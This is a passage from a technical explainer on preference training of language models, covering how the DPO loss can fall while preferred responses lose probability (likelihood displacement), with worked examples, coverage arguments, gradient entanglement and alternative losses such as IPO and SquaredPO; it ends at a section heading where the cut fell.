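# When preference training makes undesired responses more likely

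## How preference training works, and how its loss can fall while the preferred response becomes rarer

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. Developers take prompts that each have two responses, one marked as better, and adjust the model to make the better kind of response more common. The best-known method that works directly on such comparisons is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

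In DPO and many related methods, the loss, which is the number that training reduces, can fall steadily while the response that raters preferred becomes less probable than it was before training. Other responses then become more probable, and sometimes these are much worse. This can happen because of how the loss is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to whole responses.

### From tokens to preference pairs

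A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt x and whatever part of the response already stands, it computes a vector, the hidden embedding. It multiplies this vector by a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, software draws one token, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product:

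p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Length alone lowers this product, however good the response is. Two hundred tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of about seven in ten billion. To avoid such small numbers, researchers work with the log probability, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is −1.02 for the short response and −21.1 for the long one. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so when some responses become less likely, others must become more likely.

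The simplest way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example responses and train the model to raise the log probability of each one, token by token. This teaches the model to respond in the form of an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through SFT and later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

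SFT data contains only examples to copy, so it carries no information about which of two plausible answers is worse. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models on the better responses alone. The models barely improved at giving those responses more probability than the worse ones. A preference pair adds the comparison by combining a prompt with a preferred response y+ and a dispreferred response y−.

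The two responses may come from the model in training (on-policy data) or from other models or people (off-policy data), and either a person or another model may choose the preferred one. Most popular data sets are now synthetic, according to Lambert. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took the preferred responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

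### Reward models and RLHF

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a model that has been through SFT. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score r(x, y). Raters give verdicts, though, and not scores, so the fit needs an assumption that links the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

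P(y+ beats y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that raters choose y+ is 50%. It rises to about 73% if y+ scores one point higher and about 88% if it scores two points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Developers train the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), averaged over the pairs.

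In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score is only a stand-in for what people want. A model that chased it without limit would end up writing text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, so the objective includes a penalty for leaving the starting point:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

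The average is over prompts and the model's own responses. The reference model p_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] over responses that the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so lowering it lets the model move further from the reference to increase reward.

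All this is expensive. RLHF involves training more than one large network, and the language model has to keep producing fresh text throughout.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO removes most of that cost with a piece of algebra. For any fixed reward, the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

p_opt(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they total one. Dividing the objective by −β and rearranging gives the divergence between p and the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on p, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same, so the best p is the one given by the formula.

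Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [p_opt(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices that contains two language models and no reward model. Write p, the model in training, in place of p_opt, take the negative logarithm, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

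loss = −log σ( β log [p(y+ | x) / p_ref(y+ | x)] − β log [p(y− | x) / p_ref(y− | x)] )

The implicit reward of a response y is β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]. It is positive if the response is more probable than under the reference model and negative if it is less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of y+ minus that of y−, and the loss depends only on this margin.

The loss multiplies the log ratios by β, so a smaller β requires a larger change in probability to reach the same margin. Chen and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for perfect training on perfect data. If a share α of raters prefers y+, training multiplies the ratio p(y+) / p(y−) by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). When three in four raters prefer y+, that factor is 3 at β = 1 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1. Most data sets record a single verdict rather than α. DPO then treats the verdict as certain, so every increase in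 the margin lowers the loss a little more.

Each training step has two parts, one that raises the log probability of y+ and one that lowers the log probability of y−. The same weight scales both, and it is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Because both parts act on the same parameters, the part that lowers y− can also lower y+, and y+ becomes less likely if this effect is larger than the increase from the first part.

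The question matters in practice because DPO spread quickly. Lambert lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with it or a variant. In the November 2026 edition, Lambert judges reinforcement learning slightly better in direct comparisons, but says developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because these methods are simple.

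### A falling loss and a halved response

Consider a single prompt and a reference model that gives the preferred response 0.40, the dispreferred response 0.30 and all other responses together 0.30. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only ratios enter the loss, so the arithmetic is the same.) After training, the numbers are these:

| | Reference model | Trained model | Trained ÷ reference |
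|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Dispreferred response | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 0.30 | 0.77 | 2.57 |

Let β be 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After training, the implicit reward is log 0.5 = −0.693 for the preferred response and log 0.1 = −2.303 for the dispreferred response. The margin is 1.609, so the loss is −log σ(1.609) = 0.182. The loss has fallen by about three quarters even though the preferred response is half as likely as it was before training.

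The preferred response became less likely by a factor of 2 and the dispreferred one by a factor of 10, and the loss depends only on the ratio of these factors, which is 5. A model that gave the preferred response a probability of 0.60 and the dispreferred one 0.09 would have exactly the same loss. In the example, 0.47 of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) states the general rule that whenever the changes to the two responses add up to less than zero, probability shifts to text that is not in the training data.

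It is easy to say that preference training "worked" and to mean any of four different things.

The loss falls as the margin grows. A larger margin means that the preferred response has gained more than the dispreferred one, or lost less, relative to the reference model. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, also depends on this relative change, and it is 100% in the example.

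The loss can fall without the preferred response becoming more likely, as in the example. Anyone who runs DPO can check for this, because the original code logs the implicit reward of each response alongside the loss. A negative reward for the preferred response means that it has become rarer.

A ranking is correct when the trained model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the dispreferred one, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. In the example, the ranking is correct before and after training, but this is not always the case. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response 0.10 and the dispreferred one 0.40, and training moves them to 0.15 and 0.30. Both probabilities have moved in the intended direction and the margin is positive, yet the model is still twice as likely to write the dispreferred response. Chen and colleagues consider ranking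 accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive text sampled from the model, not from its ratio to the reference model. They found that ranking accuracy was below 60% for most of the well-known preference-tuned models they tested.

Developers ultimately want the model to generate better text. They usually measure this by the win rate, the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The other three quantities don't determine the win rate, because they concern two fixed responses and a model can write anything. In the example, 77% of what it writes is neither of the two. Chen and colleagues observed that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while a model was still close to its reference, and moved in opposite directions once it had gone too far from it.

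A fall in the preferred response's probability does not by itself show that the model's text has become worse. In the original DPO experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or improved on RLHF in the quality of summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### Likelihood displacement

Several groups noticed in 2024 that the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses tend to fall during DPO training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) credits the observation to six papers from that year, with first authors Pal, Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and Liu.

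Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, trained models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems, mixed with general preference data. The implicit reward of the preferred responses fell below zero under DPO, but stayed positive and kept rising under two other preference losses, KTO and NCA. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.5 over twelve tests before preference training, which fell to 44.5 with DPO and rose to 48.8 with KTO. Its score on LeetCode programming problems fell from 20.0 to 8.3 with DPO. DPO training of the 70-billion-parameter model failed because the rewards fell without limit.

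Yuan and colleagues suspect that the fall in the preferred response's probability matters more in reasoning than in conversation. A conversational prompt has many good answers, so probability that leaves one may well move to another. This is less likely for a mathematics problem, which has few correct solutions and many wrong ones. The idea is plausible, but their direct support is a match between final reward and test score across only three algorithms.

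Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, saw the same decline in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, and argued that it should be expected. The implicit reward, averaged over responses generated by the reference model, equals −β · KL(p_ref ‖ p), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses, so these resemble the reference model's own responses and must also lose probability on average. When the researchers skipped SFT, the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

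SFT cannot fully explain the fall, however, because Razin and colleagues also produced it in models without an initial SFT phase, and even when they trained on a single prompt with responses one token long. They named the effect likelihood displacement and defined it as occurring when training has lowered both the preference loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses in the data. The same definition applies to a single pair. Because the general version averages log probabilities, it can hold even when most preferred responses become more likely. For example, one response whose log probability drops by 50 outweighs forty-nine whose log probabilities rise by 1 each.

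The definition does not mention the dispreferred response, but other writers describe both responses and use slightly different terms. Lambert writes of "preference displacement". Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, use "probability displacement" to mean that both probabilities fall towards zero, and they cite eleven papers on it. Displacement also occurs with methods other than DPO. *Suan* (2026) puts most direct preference losses into one general form and traces displacement to that form's gradient.

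Likelihood displacement happens even when every label is correct, whereas a model that learns to flatter because raters reward flattery has learned from faulty labels.

Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they say the same thing in other words, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. In one of their experiments, training a chat model to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate by more than half. In the worked example, the 0.77 could belong to paraphrases of the preferred response or to answers that no rater would accept, and the loss would be 0.182 in either case.

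## What the loss leaves undecided about every other response

The DPO loss does not depend on which responses outside the pair gain probability. This follows from the formula, so it holds for any optimiser, learning rate or network.

### Equal ratios give equal losses

With its terms collected, the loss for one pair is

loss = log(1 + (R_ref / R)^β), where R = p(y+ | x) / p(y− | x)

R_ref, the same ratio in the reference model, never changes, so training can lower the loss only through R. If both probabilities halve, R stays the same. The freed probability goes to other responses, and the formula has no term for them. A model that gives the two responses probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0003 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.20 and 0.03, though the first model writes something else more than 99% of the time.

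DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, which has exactly one best model for a given reward. That model minimises the DPO loss, but so do many others. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a model can be optimal for the DPO loss if it agrees with the RLHF optimum on the responses in the data, so the loss does not determine its behaviour on other responses.

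Enough comparisons would remove this freedom. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum exists and is unique under general sampling distributions, apart from a constant added to every response's score, which drops out because probabilities sum to one. Uniqueness requires comparisons that connect every response to every other, directly or through other responses. A typical preference data set has only two of the countless possible responses to each prompt. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues' first results suggested that DPO generalises outside its data about as well as RLHF, but they called for more study.

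### When every label agrees

The loss also does not determine how large R should become. Under the formula from Chen and colleagues, perfect training at β = 10, a very strong setting, multiplies the reference ratio by 1.6 when 99 in 100 raters agree and by 2.5 when 9,999 in 10,000 do, but the factor is infinite when they all agree. So β can keep the model near the reference unless all raters agree.

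Most pairs in preference data have a single label, so the observed preference is usually unanimous. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) bases its criticism of DPO on this point. If 80% of people would prefer y+ and the only rater chooses it, the observed share is 100%. Even with three raters, all three would choose y+ about half the time. The Bradley-Terry model can match a share of 100% only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy then gives y− a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

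In a test with three possible responses, a, b and c, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues supplied one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps at several strengths of regularisation. DPO always ended with nearly all the probability on a, even with the strongest regularisation.

β still affects how far the model must move to reach a given loss. To bring the loss down to 0.01, R has to grow about a hundredfold at β = 1 and by a factor of about 10²⁰ at β = 0.1. Beyond that point the loss keeps falling, only more slowly. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, conclude that β can limit the speed at which training approaches the extreme solution but cannot change the destination. Developers can stop training early, of course, and then the result depends on when they stop.

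When RLHF uses the same unanimous labels, its reward model should in theory also learn infinite differences in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it doesn't, because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can outweigh them. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

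The remedy from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives the margin a finite target by penalising the squared distance between log(R / R_ref) and 1/(2β). If two responses start at 0.5 each and the label always favours the first, IPO settles at 0.62 for the first response when β = 1 and at 0.99 when β = 0.1, whereas DPO pushes that probability towards 1 in both cases. But the IPO loss also depends only on R, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it doesn't determine how much probability the pair keeps in total. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add a third response that never appears in the data and find infinitely many models that minimise the IPO loss.

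### A third response takes the probability

The infinite margin and the missing terms together allow a much worse outcome than either does alone. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) constructed a case with one prompt and three responses. The reference model gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The data contain one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the trained probabilities of the first and second responses, and it reaches its minimum whenever b is 0 and a is not. A model that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 is therefore optimal, although the third response was impossible before training and no rater has judged it. RLHF cannot produce this model, because its solution multiplies each reference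 probability by a factor, which leaves the third response at 0.

Real language models give every text some probability, so the zero in this example is artificial, but the problem also occurs without it. In the table below, the reference model gives the third response a probability of 0.10, and β is 1.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Not in the data | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
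| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.57 |
| Model 2 | 0.0089 | 0.0001 | 0.991 | 0.011 | 2.24 |

Model 1 is the intended result of this training. Model 2 almost never writes the preferred response, yet it has the same DPO loss. The two models differ in KL divergence, which is part of the RLHF objective. Model 2 would do better under that objective only if the reward model scored the third response almost two points above the preferred one.

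Fisch and colleagues proved a general version, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set the probability of each response independently. The model then reaches the lowest possible DPO loss exactly when every dispreferred response has zero probability and every preferred response has more than zero. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses that are not in the data. They describe this as an odd form of overfitting, in which the model fits the training labels perfectly but almost never produces anything like the preferred responses.

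Their first assumption is close to ordinary practice, in which each pair has one or a few annotations, but the second is less so. A large network has ample capacity to fit the labels, but its responses share parameters, so changing the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. Where the probability goes then depends on the structure of the model. Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a bag-of-words model, which scores a text by how often each word occurs and disregards word order. If "the cat sat" is preferred to "the cat slept", "the" and "cat" occur in both responses and cancel, so DPO raises the score of "sat" and lowers that of "slept". As the margin grows without limit, the most probable three-word text becomes "sat sat sat". The preferred response ends up with almost no probability because the scores of "the" and "cat" did not rise.

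Xu and colleagues also tested small neural networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. The training data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered responses above the reference level, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model trained for RLHF made similar errors, giving high scores to some responses that were not in its data, but the KL penalty kept these errors out of the final model.

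### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to describe how much data would prevent this. Coverage measures how much of what the model might come to say is included in the data. Their strongest version, global coverage, requires that, for some fixed number C, no possible model gives any response more than C times its probability under the source of the data, which they take to be the reference model.

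If global coverage holds, DPO falls short of the best score on the RLHF objective by at most an amount proportional to C · √ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implicit reward on responses from the reference model. But some model could put all its probability on a single text, so C is at least the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, C is at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the bound useless.

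RLHF needs a limit on the same ratio only for models near the reference, because its solution cannot move far from the reference. The reference has a KL penalty of zero, so the solution's average reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference's average reward. If all rewards lie between −R′ and R′, no model can exceed the reference's average reward by more than 2R′, so the solution's KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed 2R′/β. DPO has no comparable limit, since its loss contains only responses from the data. RLHF computes its penalty on text the model has just generated, so a response that the reference rarely produces is penalized as soon as the model starts to generate it.

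Song and colleagues showed that DPO can fail without global coverage, improving on a construction by Xu and colleagues that relied on unanimous preferences and unlimited reward errors. Suppose that β is 1, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the RLHF optimum gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for each of the first two responses, their probabilities become 0.792 and 0.198, and the remaining 0.01 goes to the third. The ratio between the first two is still 4, so the DPO loss is unchanged. But the model now sometimes gives a response that the reference model never gives, so its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

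The divergence is infinite only because the reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in a billion, the response would add only about 0.16 to the divergence. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, argue that although Song and colleagues show that such a model exists, it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce it. (They also find that DPO can fail even with perfect coverage, if the model cannot represent the true reward.) RLHF's guarantee also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, because an unlimited score for the third response would ruin RLHF in the same way. Song and colleagues assume such a bound, which developers commonly enforce by clipping or normalising the scores.

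Experiments give the argument some support. Song and colleagues added the missing term to DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on the usual pairs but also samples fresh text from the model and uses it to penalise the model's KL divergence from the reference. The fresh text needs no labels. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, the divergence after training was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO, and the win rate was 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. HyPO still did worse than RLHF, so the missing penalty probably does not explain the whole difference between DPO and RLHF.

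Xu and colleagues changed the starting model. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, then trained it with DPO on a safety data set whose responses came from other sources. Only 55.4% of its answers were safe. Fine-tuning on safe responses from that data set before DPO raised the share to 71.8%. This fits the coverage account, though the extra fine-tuning also taught safe answers directly. In a third set-up, they had the model write new responses, labelled them with a reward model, and repeated the process. After four rounds, 99.9% of answers were safe, close to RLHF's 99.5%, but the answers were much less helpful than RLHF's.

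Unseen responses can also turn out well without more coverage. In simulations by Song and colleagues, DPO found the best unseen response when all responses shared a few measurable features. When the responses had nothing in common, it raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

### Which penalties resist displacement

Another approach keeps the data and changes the penalty from which the loss derives. Pipano and colleagues studied the family of f-divergences, which measure the distance between two models as

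D_f = sum over all y of p_ref(y | x) · f(t), where t = p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)

Here f is a function with f(1) = 0, and t is the factor by which a response's probability has changed. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. If another f replaces it in the RLHF objective, the DPO derivation leads to

loss = −log σ( β f′(t₊) − β f′(t₋) )

where f′ is the slope of f, and t₊ and t₋ are the factors for the preferred and dispreferred responses. For KL the slope is log t + 1, the ones cancel, and the result is ordinary DPO.

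Pipano and colleagues give two conditions on f. The first, which determines whether the derivation works, is that the slope of f goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero (assuming the slope has a limit there). Giving a response zero probability is then never optimal, so every response keeps some probability, as the derivation requires. Earlier work also required f to be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, but Pipano and colleagues proved this unnecessary.

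The second condition, which concerns displacement, is that f must have its lowest point at t = 1 or above. This condition is needed because the same loss can also be derived from a problem whose penalty adds up f(t) only over the responses in the data and leaves all others unpenalized. Under this restricted penalty, a model can lower its penalty by making the preferred response rarer, because t log t is negative between 0 and 1. In the full KL divergence, increases elsewhere always make up for this, but the restricted penalty leaves them out.

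If f reaches its minimum at some c no greater than 1, and some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best model for the restricted problem gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability. For KL, c is 1/e, so even the preferred response falls to 37% of its reference probability or less. The assumption about rewards is mild, because the data usually contain two responses and the unseen response can be any other text.

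When c = 1, this result no longer implies a fall, but it doesn't set a lower bound either. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient, and they leave finding a sufficient one to future work.

The new loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which meets both conditions. Its slope is (log t)/t, and the division by t makes a large practical difference. The experiments used β = 0.01. If the preferred response keeps its probability, the dispreferred response must become about 10²⁰⁰ times less likely to bring the DPO loss down to 0.01 at this β. SquaredPO reaches the same loss when the dispreferred response is 100 times less likely.

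SquaredPO's loss also changes when both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, though not always in the helpful direction. In the first worked example, training multiplied the preferred response's probability by 0.5 and the dispreferred response's by 0.1. DPO gives the same loss to a model with factors of 1.5 and 0.3. At β = 1, SquaredPO gives practically zero loss to the first model, in which the preferred response lost half its probability, and about 0.014 to the second, in which it gained.

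Pipano and colleagues compared the losses by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for up to four passes through the data. They included χPO, an earlier loss whose f has its lowest point between those of the other two. The win rates compare each trained model with the model before training.

| Loss | Lowest point of f | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
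| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

The order after four passes matches the theory's prediction. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and different data, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO. So far SquaredPO has mainly improved stability, since its 51% win rate means it hardly improved on the model it started from.

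## How pushing one response down can pull the other down with it

If many models have the same low loss, the training steps determine which one results. A short calculation shows when a step that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response also lowers that of the preferred one.

### One training step

The gradient of a response's log probability contains one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes as that parameter increases. Here, s_w is the gradient for the preferred response (the winner) and s_l is the gradient for the dispreferred response (the loser). Moving the parameters along s_w makes the preferred response more likely, and moving them against s_l makes the dispreferred response less likely.

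A preference loss combines the two moves. If the loss depends on the model only through the two log probabilities, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

η · (d_w s_w − d_l s_l)

where η is the learning rate. The weight d_w is the rate at which the loss falls as the preferred log probability rises, and d_l is the rate at which the loss rises with the dispreferred one. As Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, observe, the model and the data fix the two gradients, so the choice of loss affects only the weights.

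For a small step, the change in a log probability is the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. (To get the inner product of two lists, multiply the matching entries and add up the results.) Dividing by η gives the rates of change:

preferred: d_w |s_w|² − d_l (s_w · s_l)

dispreferred: d_w (s_w · s_l) − d_l |s_l|²

Here |s_w|² is the squared length of s_w, which is its inner product with itself. The term d_w |s_w|² is the intended push on the preferred response. The other term in that line is a side effect of lowering the dispreferred response, and it works against the intended push whenever s_w · s_l is positive. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) named this mutual dependence "gradient entanglement".

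In DPO both weights equal β(1 − σ(margin)), so their ratio is always 1. The preferred response then becomes less likely when

s_w · s_l > |s_w|²

and the dispreferred response becomes more likely when s_w · s_l > |s_l|². The margin grows in either case, because its rate of change is proportional to |s_w − s_l|², which is never negative.

Suppose that s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If we leave out the common weight, the log probability of the preferred response changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and that of the dispreferred response at 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The gap between them grows at a rate of 2.6, so the loss falls while both responses become less likely.

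The preferred response can become less likely in this way only if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient, because the cosine between the two gradients must exceed |s_w| / |s_l|, and no cosine exceeds 1. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the dispreferred gradient was longer. This is partly because of how models turn scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, the gradient of a token's log probability with respect to the scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.01 has a gradient 99 times as long as one with probability 0.99. As training makes the dispreferred response less likely, its gradient tends to get even longer.

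### Three ways for the margin to grow

The margin can grow while both responses become more likely, while both become less likely, or while only the dispreferred one becomes less likely. Which of these happens depends on the ratio d_w/d_l. In the example, the preferred response's probability stops falling when the ratio reaches 1.2, and the dispreferred response's probability starts to rise when the ratio passes 4 / 1.2 = 3.33. Between these values, only the dispreferred response becomes less likely. The table keeps d_l at 1 and varies d_w.

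| d_w/d_l | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +2.4 |
| 4 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

The gap grows fastest with DPO's equal weights, the only row in which the preferred response falls. Anyone who compared the three settings by their margins would choose that one. (Above a ratio of 14 the gap would shrink, because the dispreferred response would rise faster than the preferred one.)

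Chen, Wu and colleagues call the range of suitable ratios the disentanglement band. For a positive cosine c, it runs from c · |s_l| / |s_w| to |s_l| / (c · |s_w|), so it narrows as the gradients align. With the same gradient lengths and a cosine of 0.95, only ratios between 1.90 and 2.11 would lower only the dispreferred response. If the cosine is zero or negative, every positive ratio does so.

The importance of staying inside the range depends on the purpose of training. In safety training, the dispreferred response may be one the model should never write, and if both responses become more likely, the model writes it more often. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues worry about both responses becoming less likely when the preferred ones are worth copying, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems or answers from a stronger model.

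Setting d_l to zero would remove the interference, but it would leave only SFT on the preferred responses, and lowering the likelihood of worse responses is useful. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compared many training methods and found that those that lower the likelihood of some responses, or train on the model's own samples, generally do better and move probability between responses faster than methods that only raise the likelihood of given examples.

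### What happens in training

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a data set of paired summaries of Reddit posts. They made one pass through the data with each of several losses and tracked the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred summaries in held-out pairs. The two log probabilities tended to rise and fall together from step to step, and their overall direction depended on the loss.

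| Loss | Ratio d_w/d_l | Overall trend |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Both fell |
| SimPO | Length of y− divided by length of y+ | Both fell, as averages per token |
| SPPO | Above 1 | Preferred rose, dispreferred fell |
| CPO | Above 1, growing with the margin | Preferred rose |

SimPO divides each log probability by the number of tokens in the response. If the dispreferred response is twice as long as the preferred one, the ratio is 2, which can offset the larger gradient from the extra tokens. SPPO pulls each log probability towards a separate target. CPO adds an SFT term for the preferred response, with weight λ. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, its ratio is 21 when the two responses are equally likely, far above the range in the worked example. A ratio that high protects the preferred response's probability but can easily raise the dispreferred response's probability too.

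The fall under DPO can be large. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on pairs of assistant replies from Anthropic's HH data set. The log probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 on average, and a fall of that size makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. The log probability of the dispreferred responses fell by 26.35 on average, so the margin, before multiplication by β, still grew by 14.45.

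Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the weight condition more directly. They trained four models with between 410 million and 7 billion parameters, estimated the gradients during training, and checked whether each loss kept its ratio inside the range. On Pythia-410M, the ratios for DPO and IPO repeatedly fell below the range, and the log probabilities of both responses fell. The ratio for CPO often approached or passed the upper limit, and both log probabilities rose.

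They also examined losses that have a separate term for each response. One of these, DIL-BCE, has the weights

d_w = 1 / (1 + t₊) and d_l = t₋ / (1 + t₋)

where t₊ and t₋ are again the factors by which training has changed the two probabilities. Before training both factors are 1, so the ratio is 1, exactly as in DPO. As the dispreferred response becomes rarer, d_l shrinks and the ratio rises. If the gradients in the worked example stayed constant, the ratio would pass 1.2 once the dispreferred response had lost a little over a quarter of its probability, and the preferred response would then start to recover. This fits what Chen, Wu and colleagues saw in training, where the desired pattern often appeared only after an early stage. DIL-BCE kept its ratio well inside the range.

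Separate terms do not guarantee this result. DDRO, another loss of the same type, left the range on Pythia-2.8B, and the log probabilities departed from the desired pattern. Staying inside the range does not guarantee it either. When Mistral 7B was trained with CPO, both log probabilities fell for short periods even though reward calibration, Chen, Wu and colleagues' method for adjusting the weights, kept the ratio largely within the range.

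Such exceptions are expected because the formulas describe a very small step on a single pair. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained on batches of 32 pairs with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update to each parameter. Each of the other pairs also affects how quickly the preferred response's probability changes. Razin and colleagues proved that other pairs can make that probability fall further, most obviously when the same text is the dispreferred response to another prompt, but sometimes also when the other pair's responses are quite different.

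### The tokens that link the two responses

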